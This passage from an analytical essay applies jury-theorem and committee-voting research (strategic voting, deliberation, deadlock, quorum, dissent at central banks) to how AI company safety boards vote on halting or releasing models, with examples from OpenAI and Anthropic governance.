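So far, members have voted sincerely, meaning as their own evidence suggested. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that this is often irrational, even when all members want the same thing. In their model, everyone voting sincerely is not a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

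A vote matters only when it changes the outcome, and a member can work out what evidence the others would have to hold for that to happen. Suppose the charter requires all five votes to release a model, and every member thinks a missed danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm. It is then worth halting any model with more than a one-in-11 (about 9 percent) chance of being dangerous.

A member who has flagged the model can change the result only if the other four all vote to release, because a single vote to halt blocks the release. If those four are voting on their own evidence, none of them found anything wrong. With only one flag among five members, the chance of danger is 0.4 percent, lower than the 5 percent chance before anyone looked. So the member should vote to release, despite having flagged the model.

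However, if every member reasoned this way, all five would always vote to release, and their votes would reveal nothing. A member with a flag would then have only that flag to go on. It implies a 16 percent chance of danger, which is enough to justify a halt. In equilibrium, members with a flag therefore vote to halt some of the time, with a probability *s* that leaves them indifferent between their two votes:

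(1/19) × (0.7 ÷ 0.2) × [(1 − 0.7*s*) ÷ (1 − 0.2*s*)]⁴ = 1/10.

The first term is the initial odds of danger, the second is the effect of the member's own flag, and the third is what the member learns from four colleagues voting to release. The right side is the odds at which the two errors balance. The solution is *s* = 0.27, so members who have flagged a model vote to halt it only about a quarter of the time.

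The resulting board halts 65 percent of dangerous models and 24 percent of safe ones. Majority rule does better, at 84 percent and 6 percent. It also gives members no reason to vote against their evidence. A member's vote decides the outcome when exactly two of the other four members have a flag. If that member also has a flag, the chance of danger given three flags is 24 percent, so voting to halt makes sense. If not, the chance given two flags is 3 percent, so voting to release makes sense.

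Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) made this argument about criminal juries in *Convicting the Innocent*. Lawyers had long defended unanimous verdicts as a protection for innocent defendants. In the model, requiring unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals more likely, and the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise with the size of the jury. The AI example follows the same pattern. When a release must be unanimous, 30 percent of dangerous models get through with three members, 35 percent with five and 39 percent with nine, and the share approaches 43 percent as the board grows. A later paper, *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, calls the persistence of wrongful convictions in very large juries the Jury Paradox.

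Requiring four of the five votes for a release does much less damage. Members with a flag then vote to halt 78 percent of the time, and the board stops 87 percent of dangerous models and 18 percent of safe ones. If members voted sincerely, it would stop 97 percent of dangerous models and 26 percent of safe ones.

The paradox also depends on members being less cautious than the rule. If they thought a missed danger was 300 times as bad as a false alarm, they would want a halt after a single flag among five, and they would vote sincerely under unanimity. A very strict rule in a charter may therefore fail to make a board cautious if its drafters care more about missed dangers than the members do. A single member who cares as much as the drafters would change this, because under unanimity that member can block any release alone.

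Having members vote one after another does not remove the problem, at least in theory. According to *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, Dekel and Piccione showed in 2000 that the same predictions still hold.

### Do people really vote this way?

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 1997; journal version 2000) tested whether people follow this subtle reasoning. Players had to identify which of two jars their group faced, one standing for guilt and the other for innocence. Each privately drew a ball that indicated the correct jar 70 percent of the time. Groups had three or six members and needed either a majority or a unanimous vote to convict. In some rounds they took a straw vote first.

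When conviction required a unanimous vote, many players whose ball pointed to innocence still voted to convict. With no straw vote, 36 percent did so in groups of three and 48 percent in groups of six, compared with the 31 and 65 percent that the theory predicts. Players did this much less often under majority rule, so at least some of them seem to have understood when their vote would decide the outcome.

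The group verdicts did not fit the theory as well. Groups convicted the innocent less often under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. A fairly small difference in how individuals vote can produce this reversal, because every member must vote to convict. If everyone with a guilty signal and 65 percent of those with an innocent signal vote to convict, a group of six convicts an innocent defendant 19 percent of the time. If the 65 percent drops to 48, the conviction rate falls to about 7 percent, which is also the rate the theory predicts for majority rule. Any votes to acquit from players with guilty signals lower it further.

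People therefore do vote strategically, but not enough to produce the paradox reliably. On this evidence, a unanimity rule for releases would probably let fewer dangerous models through than majority rule, as its supporters expect, but it would also raise many more false alarms. However, the players were students in a short game who had no view of their own about which error was worse. Directors with legal advice and several days to think may behave more as the theory predicts.

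### What changes when members talk first

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors never speak to each other, and there are no hung juries because anything short of a unanimous conviction is an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) argues that allowing either discussion or hung juries, both realistic changes, can restore sincere voting. Under fairly general conditions, unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

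One change is to allow mistrials. If a split jury leads to a new trial, a lone vote to acquit no longer frees the defendant, so jurors have less reason to suppress it. A board could copy this by ordering more tests whenever its members are split. In the example above, one flag among five leaves a 0.4 percent chance of danger. If a false alarm delays a release by 30 days and a missed danger is ten times as bad, the lone objector should accept about one extra day of delay for a test that settles the question. If it is 100 times as bad, 11 days would be reasonable.

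The other change is to let jurors communicate. In Coughlan's model, they take a straw vote, see the count and then hold the formal vote. If all five members of the AI board want the same thing, they have no reason to lie in the straw vote. Everyone then agrees to hold the model back if the straw vote shows three flags and to release it if it shows two. The formal vote is unanimous in both cases, so the official threshold makes no difference. In Guarnaschelli and colleagues' straw votes, most players reported their signals honestly, but they gave their own signal too much weight in the final vote.

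Straw votes allow only limited discussion. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) let players send each other messages. Players again had private clues about which of two jars was the right one. Groups of nine voted by simple majority, a two-thirds majority or unanimity. In some groups all members wanted the same thing, and in others their interests conflicted.

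When players could not talk, the three rules led to significantly different outcomes, in the directions theory predicts. When they could talk, these differences shrank considerably, and groups made better decisions under all three rules. Players mostly shared what they knew, in messages to the whole group.

*Deliberative Voting*, the theory behind this experiment, helps explain why. Once discussion leads everyone to plan to vote the same way, no single member can change the result under any rule short of unanimity, so nobody gains by voting differently. A plan that works with a threshold of five votes out of nine therefore also works with six.

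For an AI board, this suggests that time to talk may matter more than whether halting a release takes three votes or four. Ease of talking matters too. When later experimenters charged players for communicating, the differences between voting rules returned, because players kept talking a lot only when unanimity was required for either verdict. Part-time board members have to find time for every extra call.

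### When members want different things

Coughlan's result on communication has a limit: if members are known to want different things, they won't all be fully honest in the straw vote, whatever the voting rule. This limit applies to contested safety decisions, the cases that matter most, because part of what makes them contested is that members disagree about how bad it is to halt a safe release compared with allowing an unsafe one.

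In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) use a three-person jury to explain the problem. In an equivalent example, a three-member AI board must agree unanimously to release a model. Two cautious members are willing to release it only if all three members have reassuring evidence, while a bold member is willing if at least one does. The bold member has found something worrying.

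If the bold member has worrying evidence, their report of it matters only when both colleagues have reassuring evidence. Two reassuring findings out of three are enough for the bold member to want a release but not for the others, so an honest report would block the release and a false one would get it through. Lying is also safe when a release needs a unanimous vote, because the bold member can still vote against it if the discussion reveals that the model is worse than expected.

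Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that this is a general problem with unanimity. Members will share everything they know only if it is certain that they all agree on what evidence would justify a release. This contradicts the common intuition that unanimity makes people listen to one another and share all their evidence.

Majority rule can do better, but only if members are unsure where their colleagues stand. A bold member who wants to release a model might persuade two cautious colleagues to agree by lying. But those colleagues might secretly be bold too, and both might have found problems. The same lie could then lead the board to release a model that nobody would have wanted to release, and fear of that mistake can keep members honest.

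In the paper's example, members are honest about their evidence only when they are unsure enough whether their colleagues are cautious. If each member's evidence is right 70 percent of the time, the chance that any given colleague is cautious must be between 43 and 57 percent. If the evidence is right 90 percent of the time, the range widens to between 26 and 74 percent. Asking members to declare their leanings before a discussion can therefore make them less forthcoming about evidence. Members of AI boards may already know each other's leanings. Christiano published his view of catastrophic risk when he joined OpenAI's board, so his colleagues almost certainly know which way he leans.

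Laboratory evidence is more reassuring about most people. In *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*, players knew that their colleagues had different preferences and could send one message before voting. Most told the truth and voted as the majority of the announced signals suggested, but the more sophisticated players consistently lied and then voted in their own interest. A board of former executives, generals and lawyers probably has a larger share of such players than a group of students in a laboratory.

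Two features of real boards make lying harder than in these models. The models assume *cheap talk*, meaning claims that members can make freely and nobody can check. On a real board, much of the evidence about an AI model consists of test logs, which other members can ask to see. A member is more likely to withhold a worrying result than to invent a reassuring one, and a rule that sends all results to all members would prevent much of this withholding. Other evidence may also expose a false report by contradicting it. Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013) added this possibility to the jury model in *Consistency and Communication in Committees* and found that in many cases members can share all their information even when they may disagree afterwards.

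Boards with impatient members have a reason to require more than a simple majority. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee that can keep gathering information until enough members vote for one of two options. In the model, majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members than supermajority rules are. With a higher threshold, the committee deliberates longer and decides more accurately, because a few members in a hurry cannot end the discussion.

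The committee in the model cannot stop until it has the required majority for either option, so members in a hurry must keep answering objections. On an AI board whose launches go ahead by default, members in a hurry can let time run out instead.

For a board of five, the evidence favours requiring two or three votes to halt a release. Two is better if a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm or if members share a briefing that may mislead them, and it gives impatient members less power. Three is better if a halt would last many months. Letting a single member halt a release is hard to defend, because it stops two thirds of safe models if members vote sincerely and may not stop more of the dangerous ones if they vote strategically. Requiring four or five votes is even harder to defend, unless a missed danger is hardly worse than a false alarm.

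### Abstentions and the wording of the rule

If all five members of a board vote yes or no, requiring four votes to release is the same as requiring two votes to halt, because any two votes to halt leave at most three to release. In general, on a board of *n* members who all vote, requiring *r* votes to release is the same as requiring *n* − *r* + 1 votes to halt.

The two versions can produce different results when somebody abstains. Suppose three members want to release a model, one wants to halt it and one abstains.

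| Wording of the rule | Result |
|---|---|
| A release needs four votes | Halted, because only three members support the release |
| A halt needs two votes | Released, because only one member supports the halt |
| A release needs two thirds of the votes cast | Released, because three of the four votes cast are in favour |
| A release needs two thirds of the members present | Halted if the abstaining member stays in the room (three of five), released if that member leaves (three of four) |

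An abstention counts as a vote to halt in the first row and as a vote to release in the second. Delaware's default rule for company boards also bases the number of votes needed on how many directors are present, so a director who attends but abstains makes a motion harder to pass, while one who leaves because of a conflict of interest may make it easier.

Abstentions can make the two rules' error rates very different. When all five members in the running example vote, requiring four votes to release and requiring two votes to halt both stop 97 percent of dangerous models and 26 percent of safe ones. If one member always abstains and the others vote sincerely, requiring four votes to release halts 99 percent of dangerous models and 59 percent of safe ones, while requiring two votes to halt stops 92 percent of dangerous models and 18 percent of safe ones.

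The wording also affects what a supporter of the launch must do to win. Suppose exactly two members want a halt. If a halt needs two votes, persuading one of them to abstain is enough to release the model. If a release needs four votes, an abstention isn't enough, and the supporter must persuade one of them to vote for release.

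## What happens when a board is tied or a seat is empty?

A tied vote defeats the motion, so whether a launch goes ahead depends on the default. In the committee from the first example, A and B want to delay a launch, and D and E want to go ahead. Suppose C has resigned and has no successor yet, so the vote splits two to two. If a model needs the committee's approval to launch, the motion to approve fails and the model doesn't launch. If launches go ahead unless the committee stops them, the motion to halt fails and the model launches.

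An empty seat makes a board more likely to keep its default. In the previous section's example, each member flags 70 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of safe ones, and votes accordingly. A motion needs three votes to pass whether the board has five members or four, so an empty seat removes a possible vote in favor without lowering the threshold.

| Board | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
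|---|---|---|
| Five members, either default | 84% | 6% |
| Four members, a release needs approval | 92% | 18% |
| Four members, a halt needs a vote | 65% | 3% |

The two four-member boards differ only in how they treat ties, which occur for 26 percent of dangerous models and 15 percent of safe ones. If the board has to act to stop a release, one vacancy raises the share of dangerous models it misses from 16 to 35 percent. If it has to approve each release, the same vacancy triples its false alarms.

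OpenAI's committee probably has to act to stop a release, so a tie would let the launch proceed. Stokel-Walker explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that under the company's safety framework, the chief executive or a designated alternate makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can step in. *Not For Private Gain* describes the committee's power as an effective right of approval, which would imply that a tie blocks the launch. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for Anthropic's management to defer to the board on releases. If there is none, a deadlocked board would leave the decision to management.

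### Why committees leave things as they are

A committee can be stuck without being tied if a change needs more than a simple majority. *Monetary Policy by Committee* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2010) compares four models of how central bank committees set interest rates. Under simple majority, the median member gets their preferred rate. Under consensus, a change needs a supermajority. In the third model the chair decides alone, and in the fourth the chair controls the agenda but needs a majority to accept the proposal.

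Suppose five members want rates of 3, 3.25, 3.5, 3.75 and 4 percent, the chair wants 4, and consensus requires four votes. The new rate depends on which of the four models applies, and in two of them it also depends on the current rate.

| Current rate | Simple majority | Chair as dictator | Chair sets the agenda | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25% | 3.5% | 4% | 3.75% | 3.25% |
| 3.75% | 3.5% | 4% | 3.75% | 3.75% |
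| 4.5% | 3.5% | 4% | 4% | 3.75% |

A chair who sets the agenda can raise the rate from 3.25 to 3.75 percent because the median member, who wants 3.5, finds both equally bad. If the rate is already 3.75, it stays there because the chair wants to raise it and a majority wants to lower it. Under consensus, a rate between 3.25 and 3.75 doesn't change because at most three members want to move it in the same direction. If the rate starts at 4.5 percent, four members will support cuts until it reaches 3.75. The member who wants 3.75 then has no reason to support further cuts, so the rate stays a quarter of a point above what the median member wants.

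Riboni and Ruge-Murcia fitted each model to the decisions of five central banks: the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England, the Bank of Canada and Sweden's Riksbank. They used maximum likelihood, which finds the version of each model that makes the actual decisions most probable. The consensus model fitted best at all five, including the Bank of England, whose committee formally decides by simple majority. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia infer that the committees share unwritten rules that matter more than the differences between their formal ones.

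If so, a committee will often keep a policy that most of its members want to change, and when it does act, it will do less than the median member wants. The evidence is indirect, though. A lone central bank governor who disliked frequent changes would also leave interest rates alone for long periods, and the rates don't show what members would have accepted.

Unwritten rules also seem to limit chairs. The Federal Reserve's committee always adopts the chair's proposal, with few dissents, but this may be because the chair avoids proposing anything that would fail. In *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair*, Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2020) found that a model in which the chair accommodates other members fitted the record better than one in which the chair acts as a dictator. They conclude that no chair can move far from the median view.

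For an AI board, a habit of seeking consensus could matter more than the voting threshold in the charter. Waiting for an extra vote makes the default outcome more likely, whether the default is to release a model or to halt it. In the running example, a board of five that waits for a fourth vote before halting a release stops 53 percent of dangerous models instead of 84 percent. If it waits for a fourth vote before approving a release, it stops 97 percent but raises more false alarms.

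### Blocking a change that everyone prefers

Members may block even changes they like, because each decision becomes the default for the next one. In an early draft of *The Dynamic (In)efficiency of Monetary Policy by Committee*, Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2005) showed that members who disagree and care about the future tend to stay near the interest rate they last agreed on, even when this is inefficient. A member may refuse to raise rates today for fear that colleagues will refuse to lower them later.

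*Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) applies similar reasoning to company directors. In its model, a board can keep a policy that every director considers worse than an available alternative. For example, it might keep a chief executive whom every director wants to replace.

In a simple example, two directors, A and E, must both agree before their company changes how it monitors its model for misuse. Both consider the current system useless and value it at 0 points a month. This month's agenda offers a light system, worth 1 point a month to A, who is cautious, and 4 to E. There is a 10 percent chance that next month's agenda will instead offer a strict system, worth 4 to A and 1 to E. Both directors have a year left on the board, and next month is their last chance to change anything.

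If A accepts the light system now, E will never give it up for the strict one, so A gets 12 points over the year. If A refuses, A gets nothing for the first month, but next month E will accept whichever system is proposed, since E prefers either to the current one. A can then expect 11 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4), or 14.3 points, over the remaining 11 months. So A votes against the light system, even though both directors prefer it to the current one.

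The two directors don't disagree about the current proposal, but A blocks it because they might disagree next month. There is a 90 percent chance that A will have waited for nothing. In an earlier version of the paper, Donaldson and colleagues wrote that "the fear of deadlock begets deadlock". For the same reason, a deadlock can continue after directors settle the dispute that started it. They may expect another dispute, so each still has a reason to keep a default that the others will be eager to abandon.

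Longer terms make the problem worse. If A and E had only two months left instead of twelve, A would accept the light system now, because accepting would give A 2 points and waiting would give an expected 1.3. Donaldson and colleagues find more generally that long tenure can deepen deadlock, and so can diversity among directors, because directors with different preferences expect more future conflicts. This is a difficulty for AI boards, because long terms help protect members from outside pressure and a mix of backgrounds gives a board more knowledge.

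In the model, shareholders may do better to appoint a biased director if that avoids deadlock. A chief executive may prefer unbiased or even hostile directors, because a board that can't agree on a successor can't replace the chief executive. An AI board that includes a critic of its chief executive is therefore not always more willing to act.

The main real-world example is Uber, which went without a chief executive for months after its previous one resigned in June 2017. Giorgia Piacentino recalls in Columbia Business School's *The Key to Solving Deadlocked Boards* that everyone seemed to agree that any candidate would be better than none. Meg Whitman, one of the favourites, withdrew because the board was "still too fractured to make progress". The episode fits the model, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that each faction held out for its own candidate.

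An expiry date can remove the incentive to block. Suppose A and E adopt the light system for one month, after which the old one returns unless they agree on something else. A now gets the 1 point for the first month and keeps the 14.3 points expected from waiting. E also gains, getting 44.7 points instead of 40.7. An expiry date could also help an AI board agree on a halt. Members who want to launch might refuse an open-ended halt if they expect cautious colleagues to block every attempt to lift it, but accept one that ends automatically after two weeks. The drawback is that launching becomes the default again after two weeks, even if no one has resolved the safety question.

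### Anthropic's empty seat

With Jay Kreps's seat empty, Anthropic's board had six directors in early October 2026, which made ties possible. If directors voted according to who elected them, which nothing suggests they usually do, the trust's directors would win four to three on a full board. Without Kreps, the vote would be tied three to three, and under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would decide.

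The casting vote changes the result of a tie only when Amodei supports the motion, for instance to approve a release that needs the board's consent. Without a casting vote, that motion would fail and the release would be delayed. If the trust's directors propose a halt and Amodei opposes it, a tie defeats the motion even without a casting vote.

The vacancy does more damage to a cautious majority. A motion needs four votes whether six or seven directors attend, so when one director leaves, the number needed to block it falls from four to three. The prospectus describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized members", meaning a majority of its seats. While one of the trust's four seats is empty, its directors are not a majority of those voting.

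It is unclear whether the casting vote survived the listing, which Anthropic completed on 20 November with a new charter (Anthropic, 2026). If the rule still exists, it should appear in the charter or bylaws. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic filed both with the registration statement, along with the trust agreement. It is also unclear whether the trust has filled Kreps's seat. If it has, a tie can arise only when a director is absent, abstains or steps aside.

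The vacancy on the trust could prolong the vacancy on the board. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the trust was still one trustee short when Anthropic filed the final prospectus, and that trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote. If the four sitting trustees choose directors in the same way, a two-two split over a candidate would leave a board seat empty. An appointment to one of the trust's four board seats also requires another approval, so it could stall even if the trustees agreed.

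Anthropic planned for deadlock among its seven founders, who together control 50.1 percent of the stockholder vote. If most of them can't agree on how to use it, their vote splits in the same proportion as the vote of Class A shares, the kind the public can buy, as Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Suppose three founders support one candidate for the board, three support another and one abstains. If Class A holders favour the first candidate by 60 to 40, the founders' vote also splits 60 to 40 and that candidate wins, so public investors would decide the election. This default doesn't favour the status quo, and it gives the founders a good reason to settle their differences.

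### Recusal and the loss of a quorum

When a member steps aside over a conflict of interest, the effect on the vote is much like that of a vacancy, but the result can depend on whether the member leaves the room. If Anthropic's six directors were split three to three on whether to replace the chief executive, the old charter's casting vote wouldn't apply, because the chief executive would have a conflict of interest. Under Delaware's default voting rule, the motion would pass by three votes to two if the chief executive left the room. If the chief executive stayed and abstained, it would fail, because three is not a majority of the six directors present.

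A quorum rule can give absent members a veto. Delaware's default quorum counts empty seats, so Anthropic's board still needs four directors to hold a vote when it has only six. Any three of the six can then prevent a vote by staying away, so the trust's three directors could keep the chief executive from breaking a tie. Their absence would block a release that needed the board's approval, but not one that didn't.

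An absence can stop a small committee even more easily than a full board. Under Delaware's default rule, a committee's quorum is a majority of the members then serving, so a committee of two needs both. If either Narasimhan or Liddell recused themselves and left the meeting, Anthropic's safety and risk committee could not act unless the company had adopted a different quorum rule. The full board would then have to decide the question or let the default outcome stand.

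The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate gas pipelines and wholesale electricity in the United States, lost its quorum in 2017. It has five seats and needs three members to act. Two seats were already empty when Norman Bay resigned in early February, and the commission didn't regain a quorum until August.

The loss of a quorum stopped new pipelines, because a company needs the commission's certificate before it can build one. The Nexus pipeline, which carries gas from Ohio to Michigan, had to wait until late August for its certificate. Electricity rates, by contrast, could still change, because under the Federal Power Act a utility's proposed rate change takes effect after 60 days unless the commission intervenes. Without a quorum, the two remaining commissioners could not have rejected an unfair increase even if both opposed it.

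Just before they lost their quorum, the commissioners gave staff temporary authority to accept rate changes provisionally, so that customers could get refunds if the commission later found the rates unfair. An AI board could similarly authorise a named official to pause a release whenever the board lacks a quorum. It would have to do so in advance, since a board without a quorum can't delegate anything.

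In 2014, with one seat empty, the same commission split two to two over the results of an auction that set payments to power plants in New England, and the results took effect automatically. The advocacy group Public Citizen challenged them in court, but in 2016 a federal appeals court held that it had nothing to review because the deadlocked commission had made no decision.

Congress changed the law in 2018. If a rate change now takes effect because of such a tie or the lack of a quorum, opponents can challenge the outcome as if the commission had approved it, and each commissioner must explain their position in writing. OpenAI and Anthropic have published no comparable rule for their boards. If either board deadlocked over releasing a model and the launch went ahead, outsiders might never learn that half its members had voted to stop it.

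## When do members dissent, and when do they go along?

Committee members often vote for decisions they disagree with. The best evidence comes from the Federal Reserve, whose staff kept near-verbatim records of rate-setting meetings at a time when members had no reason to expect publication. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, studied 268 meetings from 1966 to 1990 and recorded which interest rate each participant wanted. Disagreement was common, but only 8 percent of votes were dissents. Even a member whose preferred rate was a percentage point away from the committee's average was only about 6 percentage points more likely to dissent than a member whose preferred rate matched the average.

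Everyone at these meetings had the same staff forecasts. Members disagreed largely because some expected a rate change to affect mainly prices and others mainly jobs. Members of an AI board can likewise accept every number in a test report and still disagree about how much another month of testing would reveal.

### Why members go along

Members defer to the chair. When the chair's preferred rate change rose by one point, the committee's decision rose by more than 0.8 points, compared with about half that for the other governors. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia concluded that some of the chair's apparent power may come from anticipating what colleagues will accept, but a member who disagrees with the chair still has little hope of winning.

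Dissenting also seems to reduce a member's later influence. Howes and colleagues found that members who had dissented at any of the previous four meetings had about a third less influence on the committee's decision. They interpret this as punishment by the chair, but note that members may instead dissent when they can see that they will lose the next few votes too, in which case their influence would have fallen anyway.

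If dissenters really are punished, going along can be sensible. Suppose a cautious director on a board of five is certain to lose a vote. Dissenting would not change the outcome and would reduce the director's influence over the decision on the next model, so the director votes with the others and the minutes record a unanimous vote. Someone reading those minutes later could not tell whether all five were satisfied. Directors have less reason to go along if they expect only one contested decision, because they have less future influence to protect.

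How often committee members dissent depends a lot on who chairs the committee. Members were about 5 percentage points more likely to dissent under Paul Volcker and Alan Greenspan than under William McChesney Martin, and almost 12 points more likely under William Miller. So a change of chair could affect dissent about as much as a one-point gap in preferred interest rates, and in Miller's case about twice as much.

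Members may also value consensus itself. William Blair's *Dissent at the Fed and What Will Happen in 2026* quotes Fed governor Christopher Waller, who welcomed different points of view but worried about seven-to-five votes, because one member's change of mind at the next meeting could reverse the policy. An AI board that delays a launch by three votes to two has the same problem, and the majority may press the two dissenters to make the decision unanimous.

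Some people who disagree have no vote. Nineteen people take part in the Fed's discussions when every seat is filled, but only twelve vote. When three members dissented over a rate cut in December 2025, a much larger group of non-voting regional bank presidents also signalled opposition, according to Bloomberg's *‘Silent Dissents’ Reveal Growing Fed Resistance to Powell’s Cuts* (2025). At an AI company, the staff who ran the evaluations are in this position.

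### The Fed and the Bank of England

Dissent at the Fed has risen sharply. Reuters reporter Derby counted none in 2023 and two in 2024. In 2025 there were eight over interest rates. Two came in July, followed by one in September, two in October and three in December, according to Morningstar's *Just how divided is the Fed?* The Bank of England still has far more dissents for its size.

| Year | Federal Reserve, 12 voting seats | Bank of England, 9 voting seats |
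|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 dissents over rates, about 8% of votes | 24 dissents, 33% of votes |
| 2026 | At least 9 by October, or 11% of votes | 14 by November, 22% of votes |

The Fed's figure for 2026 is a minimum because it covers only the meetings in April, July and October. The four dissents in April were the most since October 1992, but the dissenters were not united. According to Axios' *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades* (2026), one governor wanted a rate cut, while three regional presidents accepted the rate but objected to wording that hinted at future cuts.

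The April meeting was also Jerome Powell's last as chair. Howes and colleagues expect more dissent when a chair is about to leave, because a departing chair can no longer punish anyone. But three members dissented in July, at the second meeting under the new chair, Kevin Warsh. No chair since the 1970s had faced so much dissent so early, according to Kitco's *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* (2026). Inflation well above target probably explains some of the dissent under both chairs.

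Both central banks publish each member's vote by name, so publication alone can't explain why their members dissent at different rates. The Bank of England expects its members to answer individually for their views, and its minutes now include a statement from each of them. Colleagues outvoted Mervyn King several times when he was governor, whereas the Fed's committee always adopts the chair's proposal. A dissenter at the Bank of England therefore has some chance of winning, and losing is less embarrassing because someone dissents and loses at most meetings.

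Even on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, members sometimes vote for an option they don't prefer. In August 2025, four members wanted to cut rates by a quarter of a point, four wanted no change, and Alan Taylor wanted a cut of half a point. No option had a majority, so the committee voted a second time, which it had never done before. Taylor switched to the quarter-point cut, and it passed five to four.

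Dissenters on the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee can also take a position before the majority does. interactive investor's *Can MPC voting history predict next interest rate move?* shows one member voting to raise rates in April 2026, two in June and three in July. The number was still three in September, but in November the committee voted eight to one to raise rates, as Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*. New data may have persuaded the others more than the dissenters did. Either way, outsiders could see from the published dissents where opinion was heading, which they cannot do when an AI board keeps its votes confidential.

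Who appoints members and where they work may also affect how often they dissent. Calomiris (2020) notes that the Federal Reserve's regional presidents cast 241 dissents between 1957 and 2013 and its governors cast 208, but presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissents between 1994 and 2013. Governors work in the same buildings as the chair in Washington, while presidents work in their own cities and owe their jobs mainly to their own banks' directors. Calomiris suspects that members now settle embarrassing disagreements before the meeting.

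The governors' restraint has since weakened. In October 2026 Governor Lisa Cook and the president of the Cleveland Fed both dissented in favor of a rate rise. This was the first time since 1992 that a governor and a regional president had dissented on the same side, according to *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026).

### What happened when the Fed's transcripts became public

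Until 1993, most members of the Fed's committee believed that staff erased the tapes of their meetings after writing the minutes. In October of that year, under pressure from Congress, Greenspan revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes first and kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the existing transcripts after a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same for transcripts of new meetings. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

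The surprise lets researchers compare meetings that members thought were private with meetings they knew would become public. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, looked at what members said as well as how they voted. Members were less willing to voice disagreement with the chair once they knew their meetings would become public.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used text analysis to study 19 members over the four years on either side of the change. They expected publication to make members prepare better, because outsiders could judge their work (*discipline*), and avoid standing out, because a lone mistake looks worse than a shared one (*conformity*).

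When discussing what to do about rates, members seem to have replaced conversation with prepared speeches. The average member made 16 percent fewer statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions, but spoke 30 percent more words and cited 45 percent more numbers.

Other things changed around 1993, including how heavily staff edited the transcripts, so Hansen and colleagues compared newer members, who still had reputations to make, with members who had about 20 more years at the Fed. In the earlier discussion of the economy, newer members increased their use of numbers much more than experienced members did, and they raised a wider range of topics. They withdrew more than experienced members from the discussion of rates, where they asked far fewer questions and became slightly less likely to disagree with Greenspan.

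The evidence that conversation declined is stronger than the evidence that dissent did. By Hansen and colleagues' own measure, spoken dissent changed significantly only for newer members relative to longer-serving ones, not for the committee as a whole. That relative change was not statistically significant when they used Meade and Stasavage's classification of dissent instead.

Newer members also gained influence. The topics they raised became better predictors of what their colleagues, especially Greenspan, discussed later. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from discipline was at least as large as the loss from conformity. But a member can change what a committee discusses without improving its decisions, and the study did not test whether the committee set better rates.

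An AI board that meets in confidence is in roughly the Fed's position before 1993. Its members can think aloud, but nobody outside will find out whether they read the test report. Publishing their discussions could encourage them to prepare, which could help a part-time board more than it helped the Fed, whose members had weeks and a large research staff to prepare with. It could also do more harm if it discouraged questions, which are the main way part-time members find the gaps in a company's briefing.

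Members can also easily evade a transcript by discussing a decision before the meeting. Laurence Meyer, a former Fed governor, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor's office in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. The Fed's committee does follow rules, similar to those of a federal open-meetings law, that discourage the whole group from meeting informally beforehand. But five directors of an AI company can settle a vote by phone the night before, leaving only the result in the transcript.

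### What company directors do instead of voting no

Formal dissent is even rarer on company boards. Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach (2013), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, studied the board minutes of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a substantial stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5 percent of the issues they discussed, and they received only one option on 99 percent of issues.

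Directors also pushed back in other ways. They asked for more information or an update on 8 percent of issues and took some initiative on another 8 percent or so. In 63 percent of meetings, they did at least one of these things or failed to vote with the chief executive. Counting requests for information, new conditions and postponed items would therefore be a better way to judge whether an AI board is doing its job than counting dissents. A board could ask management to bring at least two options to each meeting, such as a full launch and a launch to a few hundred vetted customers. A doubtful director could then support the cautious option without opposing the chief executive outright.

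Since the end of 2004, China's stock exchanges have required listed companies to disclose when an independent director dissents, and why. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao, 2016) examines votes from 2004 to 2012. Directors with more to gain from a good reputation, such as younger ones, were more likely to dissent. Dissenters later received more seats on other boards and faced a lower risk of sanctions from regulators.

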